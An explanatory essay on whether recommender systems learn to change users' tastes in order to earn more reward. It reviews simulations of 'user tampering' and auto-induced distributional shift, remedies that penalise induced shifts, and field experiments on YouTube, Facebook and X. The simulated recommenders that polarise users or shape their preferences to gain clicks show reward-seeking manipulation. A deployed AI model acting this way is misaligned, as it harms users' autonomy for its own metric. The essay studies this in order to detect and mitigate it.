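If users' tastes can change, a recommender may be able to raise its reward by changing them. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants or chooses, caused by what the recommender showed her. Suppose the app shows Ana a run of clips about a feud between two celebrities, and a month later she searches for such clips herself. That is a preference shift if the clips gave her the interest. If she was already interested and the recommender only detected it, her log would look much the same. Average interest in feuds among the app's users could also rise without anyone's tastes changing, if people who dislike feuds left the app.

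Arguments about such shifts often run three claims together:

1. Recommendations change users.
2. Training rewards a recommender for changing them.
3. Deployed recommenders have learned to change them because of that reward.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. A radio station that plays a song every hour may make listeners fond of it, even if the station chose the song at random. And a system can fail to learn a behavior that would be rewarded.

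### The incentive argument

The case for the second and third claims has four premises.

1. What the app shows Ana affects what she chooses later.
2. The training objective counts those later choices.
3. Some changes in Ana would make her easier to satisfy or predict.
4. Training can find the recommendations that produce those changes.

The first three together mean that changing Ana pays. The fourth is needed to conclude that a system will learn to do it.

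In a made-up example, an app shows Ana ten clips in a session. She taps 30% of cooking clips and 10% of feud clips, but after seeing three feud clips she would tap 45% of later ones. Ten cooking clips get 3 taps on average, while ten feud clips get 3 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.45 = 3.45. A ranker that predicts only the next tap would show cooking every time. A policy trained to maximize total taps would start with three feud clips, even though Ana will probably ignore them. The policy only has to learn that feud clips early in a session tend to be followed by more taps later, which doesn't require a concept of taste.

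### The path through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, express the argument as a causal diagram. Each recommendation affects the user's recorded behaviour, which determines the reward, and designers want the system to work along this path. But a recommendation can also affect opinions that the system doesn't observe, which opens a second path:

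recommendation → opinions → later behaviour → later reward

They call *user tampering* "learnable" if a system can raise its expected reward along the second path. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. This excludes a system that changes people only by accident. It would include one that introduces Ana to baking because she will come to love it, since the definition depends on the mechanism and not on whether the result is bad.

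Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation. A recommender shows one user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. The most left-wing of the five simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. When a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. They took this rule, in simplified form, from research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

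Showing this user only left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to bring her to the limit, showing those first would get 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

Trained with Q-learning, the recommender found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter testing their reactions, showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The strategy couldn't move the centrist's opinions, and the recommender mostly showed that user centrist posts. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who weren't part of its training.

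A much simpler rule earned about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept settling on the polarising policy when a harmless one was nearly as good. But the simple rule also polarised users a little by chance, because its random phase included posts from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would lose by never polarising anyone.

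*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Each item also has a direction, and a user values an item more the closer its direction is to her taste. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Users with tastes in some other parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes move there. Users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic model of how people choose their preferences.

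A recommender trained with reinforcement learning shifted users away from their initial tastes and towards similar ones. It got 31% more engagement than a *myopic* recommender, which optimises only the immediate reward. The myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction but by less, so a system can change preferences even when its training doesn't reward the change.

Both simulations assume the first three premises and test the fourth, in worlds with three news sources or six kinds of slate. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a learning system would act on the incentive.

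### When short-sighted training isn't enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how training on immediate reward alone can fail as a defence against the second premise. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs that the system itself caused, such as a change in who uses the app or in what they like. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if causing it would improve performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A learner may still fail to *pursue* a revealed incentive, perhaps because it has too little data.

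In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 points in the current round and raises it by 1 point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. An agent trained to maximize only the current round's reward should defect, and with an ordinary algorithm it nearly always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, the agents often cooperated. Each one still learned only from immediate reward, but the selection step favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even without a selection step, a short-sighted Q-learning agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its moves,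 so it often cooperated twice in a row and credited the second move with the bonus from the first.

They repeated the comparison with a toy news recommender trained to predict clicks. In the simulation, seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and further. The mix usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, which makes prediction easier without persuading anyone. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% caused extra change, so a weak recommender may pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail.

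### How far real systems meet the premises

Only experiments on people can test the first premise. The rest depend on how platforms train and select their models.

How far the second premise holds depends on the system. X's published ranking formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post and ignores what happens afterwards. YouTube's REINFORCE policy counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it got no credit for a taste that took weeks to develop. Its first-order approximation weakened the incentive further, because it ignored how the new policy would change users' states and later recommendations. Showing Ana feuds now to exploit her new taste later would earn full credit only if the old recommenders had also been quick to exploit it, which they probably were to some extent, because they personalised too.

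With retention rewards, users' later choices count toward the reward again. Kuaishou's retention policy discounts by 0.95 per session, so the time before a return visit 20 sessions away still counts for 36% of its full value. For someone who opens the app three times a day, 20 sessions take nearly a week. However, the policy controls only eight weights in a ranking formula. It can favour videos that get comments, but it can't choose feud clips for Ana and follow them up.

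A/B tests may restore the incentive to change users' tastes even where training is short-sighted. If one version of the app makes people easier to please within two weeks, it will show higher engagement, and the company will launch it. This resembles the selection step in population-based training, though a platform compares a few versions over weeks, while the toy recommender went through selection every ten steps. Ordinary differences in quality between versions probably matter far more than any effect on taste. But small effects could add up over years of launches, and the company wouldn't notice them without a record of users' tastes.

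The third premise is plausible, but the profitable change need not be harmful. Pinterest's reward for new interests and YouTube's exploration of new videos both brought small gains. If people with wider interests come back more often, a policy trained on return visits would be rewarded for broadening Ana's tastes.

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge. One clip has a tiny effect on anyone's taste, and Ana sees thousands of others, so the effect is hard to detect. But a neural network can pool evidence from millions of users, and a policy trained on simulated users can try any sequence of clips. Suppose the log shows that people who have just watched three feud clips tap the next one more often. A simulator fitted to that log will reproduce the pattern, and the policy can learn to use it. However, most people who watched three feud clips already liked feuds, so the policy may learn to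 create an interest in simulated users that real users would never develop.

The third claim rests on theory and toy simulations. To test it directly using Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, researchers would train the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect tastes and see whether its policy differs. A company could approximate this by freezing the tastes of its simulated users. None of the live tests at YouTube, Kuaishou, Pinterest or Spotify included such a comparison, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

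### Penalising shifts or removing the incentive

One remedy makes unwanted shifts costly. Carroll and colleagues add two terms to the engagement that a policy is trained to maximise:

objective = E[*r*(*u*ₜ) + ν₁*r*(*u*₀) + ν₂*r*(*u*ₜⁿ)]

*r*(*u*) is the value of the item the user picked, judged by the tastes *u*. Her current tastes are *u*ₜ, her initial tastes are *u*₀, and *u*ₜⁿ are the tastes she would have by now if she had seen random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. If a policy shows Ana videos that suit only her current tastes, the last two terms are low.

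| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning led users to items that had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty reversed this. The penalised policy got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one and 8% less than the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is large by the standards of companies that celebrate gains of 0.3%.

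A real platform also can't observe users' tastes directly, so it would have to infer them from the log, using a model of how tastes change and an assumption about how people choose. When Carroll and colleagues used a learned model of this kind, the penalised policy still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the model overestimated how well the manipulative policy's items matched users' initial tastes, giving them a value of 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

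Another approach is to exclude from the objective any taps gained by changing the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite work of this kind by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, which uses causal models to limit a system's ability to find opportunities for manipulation. In Ana's example, the objective would score every feud clip at her initial tap rate of 10%. Ten feud clips would then be worth 1 tap instead of 3.45, and cooking clips would score higher.

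The simplest way is to model Ana's tastes once and reward the taps the model predicts. But if Ana becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, the old model will keep predicting that she ignores it. Updating the model fairly requires knowing how her tastes would have changed without the recommender, which nobody observes. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that there is no quick solution. They suggest, but haven't tested, using reinforcement learning only for the parts of a recommender that represent other interests, such as those of creators, and a simpler method for the part that predicts what the user wants.

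Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. It worked well in their simple tests but not in the news recommender. On a platform, the equivalent might be to reshuffle users between test versions every day, but that would also hide real long-term benefits, which are the reason for running long tests.

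Removing the incentive to shift users' preferences doesn't prevent the shifts, either. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender shifted users' preferences even without that incentive.

Each of these remedies also requires someone to decide which shifts are bad. If a bread lesson leads Ana to take up baking, a recommendation has changed her tastes, and the change may be very good for her. A penalty for moving away from her initial tastes would apply equally to a shift toward baking and a shift toward feuds. Carroll and colleagues call that baseline very crude and don't want a system that keeps people as they are. Their other baseline, the tastes people develop with random recommendations, allows for some change. But a random feed also influences people, because it reflects whatever others happen to upload. In the simulation, it moved users in the opposite direction from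 the trained recommenders, but that doesn't make its direction the natural one.

Asking Ana doesn't settle the matter, because she might reject an interest beforehand that she would later value, or approve of it afterward only because the app has changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues therefore list a few shifts they consider safe and flag all others for review, instead of trying to define bad shifts. They accept that many flagged shifts will turn out to be harmless. This approach is cautious, but someone still has to do the review, and at most companies it would be people whose employer earns more when engagement rises.

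### Separating the algorithm from the user's choices

Much of the public worry about preference shifts is about politics, especially whether YouTube leads people towards extreme videos. A viewing history can't show this, because it reflects both what the viewer wanted and what the site offered. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

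The experiment started from the real viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of them drawn from the roughly 1% of histories that were heavy in far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one a random recommendation from the home page.

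The bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real person had chosen. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the person's appetite for far-right videos. People who had watched a burst of two to four far-right videos just before the bots separated went on to watch more partisan videos than most of the bots following recommendations did. The burst therefore seems to reflect a change in the person rather than a sudden push from YouTube.

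A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then watched videos from a moderate viewer's history. After about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar looked like any moderate viewer's. The home page became neutral on average at about the same point, but it still showed an occasional far-right video 90 videos later. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos instead, the home page took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

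This is good evidence that YouTube, in early 2023, did not pull people further to the extremes than they would have gone by themselves. It is little evidence about the years before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less extreme content. It is also little evidence about whether recommendations change preferences, because bots have no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a person's preference as the gap between what she watched and what the recommendations would have given her. If years of earlier recommendations had shaped her tastes, their influence would count as her own preference.

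### Experiments on people's attitudes

To find out whether recommendations change people, researchers have to vary what people see and then ask them what they think.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Depending on the participant's group, either two or three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. In the fourth experiment, participants watched assigned sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

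The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the groups' recommendations differed only mildly, so that someone choosing at random would have watched about one extra same-side video in every four. Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. The first video, which participants didn't choose, did affect the attitudes of moderates, so the method could detect persuasion.

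The longest of these experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on both platforms, and there were large changes in what they saw. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both platforms, and uncivil posts became less common on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

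Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this shows only what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it. Many people took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics. In summer 2023, the researchers tested both adding and removing the algorithm, without X's involvement. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed, the default.

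| | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No effect | No effect |

A shift of 0.12 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 40.9% of those switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed. The changes occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching the ranked feed off did not produce the opposite effect. That comparison included three times as many people, so an effect of the same size would have been visible.

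Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. X's ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who left the ranked feed didn't unfollow the accounts they had found there, so their chronological feeds kept showing posts from those accounts.

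This is the clearest evidence for the first claim and the first premise, because people's later choices changed along with their opinions. Some of the new follows may reflect discovery more than a change in taste, since people can't follow an activist they have never heard of. The explanation of the asymmetry is less certain than the effect, because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that a survey misses. The study doesn't bear on the other two claims. X's ranking may have favoured conservative activists because their posts drew reactions, and nothing in the results suggests it did so because converts are more profitable.

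*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed how much people saw of one kind of political post and left the rest of the feed alone. In summer 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that re-ordered their ranked feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and marked posts with at least four. These made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved the marked posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

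A week later, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the first could be as low as 0.15 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. During the week, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 among people who saw fewer of the posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more, but the difference in emotions had disappeared by the survey afterwards.

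Because the researchers chose the ranking, the experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel about opponents, but not that any platform's training leads it to do so. It also gives weak evidence about the third premise, since neither group differed significantly from its controls in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. If making people more hostile raised engagement a great deal, the study should have found some sign of it, but a study of this size and length could easily miss the small gains that platforms pursue.

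### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More same-side videos on offer | 15–30 minutes | Minimal |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed switched off | Three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | Warmth towards the other party changed by 2 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on | Seven weeks | Policy views became more conservative |
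| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched off | Seven weeks | None detected |

Duration doesn't fully explain the different results. Half an hour is probably too short to change a settled opinion, but a week was enough on X, while three months was not enough on Facebook and Instagram.

The comparison group matters more, because everyone in the 2020 election study had used a ranked feed for years. Any effects it had already had on their opinions and on which accounts they followed were therefore present in both groups. Measuring the effect of starting to use the ranked feed requires people who had been avoiding it. Gauthier and colleagues add that studies in which people left Facebook altogether did find political effects, which fits their explanation because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

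The studies also differ in which attitudes changed. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on Ukraine and on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, which were current news, but none in party loyalty or hostility to the other party, which people hold for years. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, probably because they targeted it. Moving the marked posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group, a far larger change in hostile content than switching between two feeds is likely to make. Milli and colleagues also found more hostility to opponents in Twitter's ranked feed than in its chronological one, but the average difference was modest.

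It is unclear how far the result applies beyond X, because nobody has run a comparable "switching on" experiment on Facebook, Instagram or YouTube. Platforms have different content and different owners. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, and a feed that promoted both sides equally might polarise people without shifting their average view, or have no effect.

### Choosing the default feed

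An Australian plan, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations. Parliament voted for it on 25 November 2026, with a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026). The law doesn't impose a chronological feed on anyone. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be opt-in.

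The X experiment suggests that opting out would affect existing and new users differently. Existing users will keep the accounts they already follow, many of which they may have found through recommendations, so their political views may hardly change. New users would avoid the first exposure, which is where Gauthier and colleagues found an effect. The number of people who opt out will depend heavily on how the notification presents the choice, since three-quarters of the X users in the study were on the default feed. People who opt out may not get a calmer or more reliable feed, because the chronological versions of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 contained more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources.
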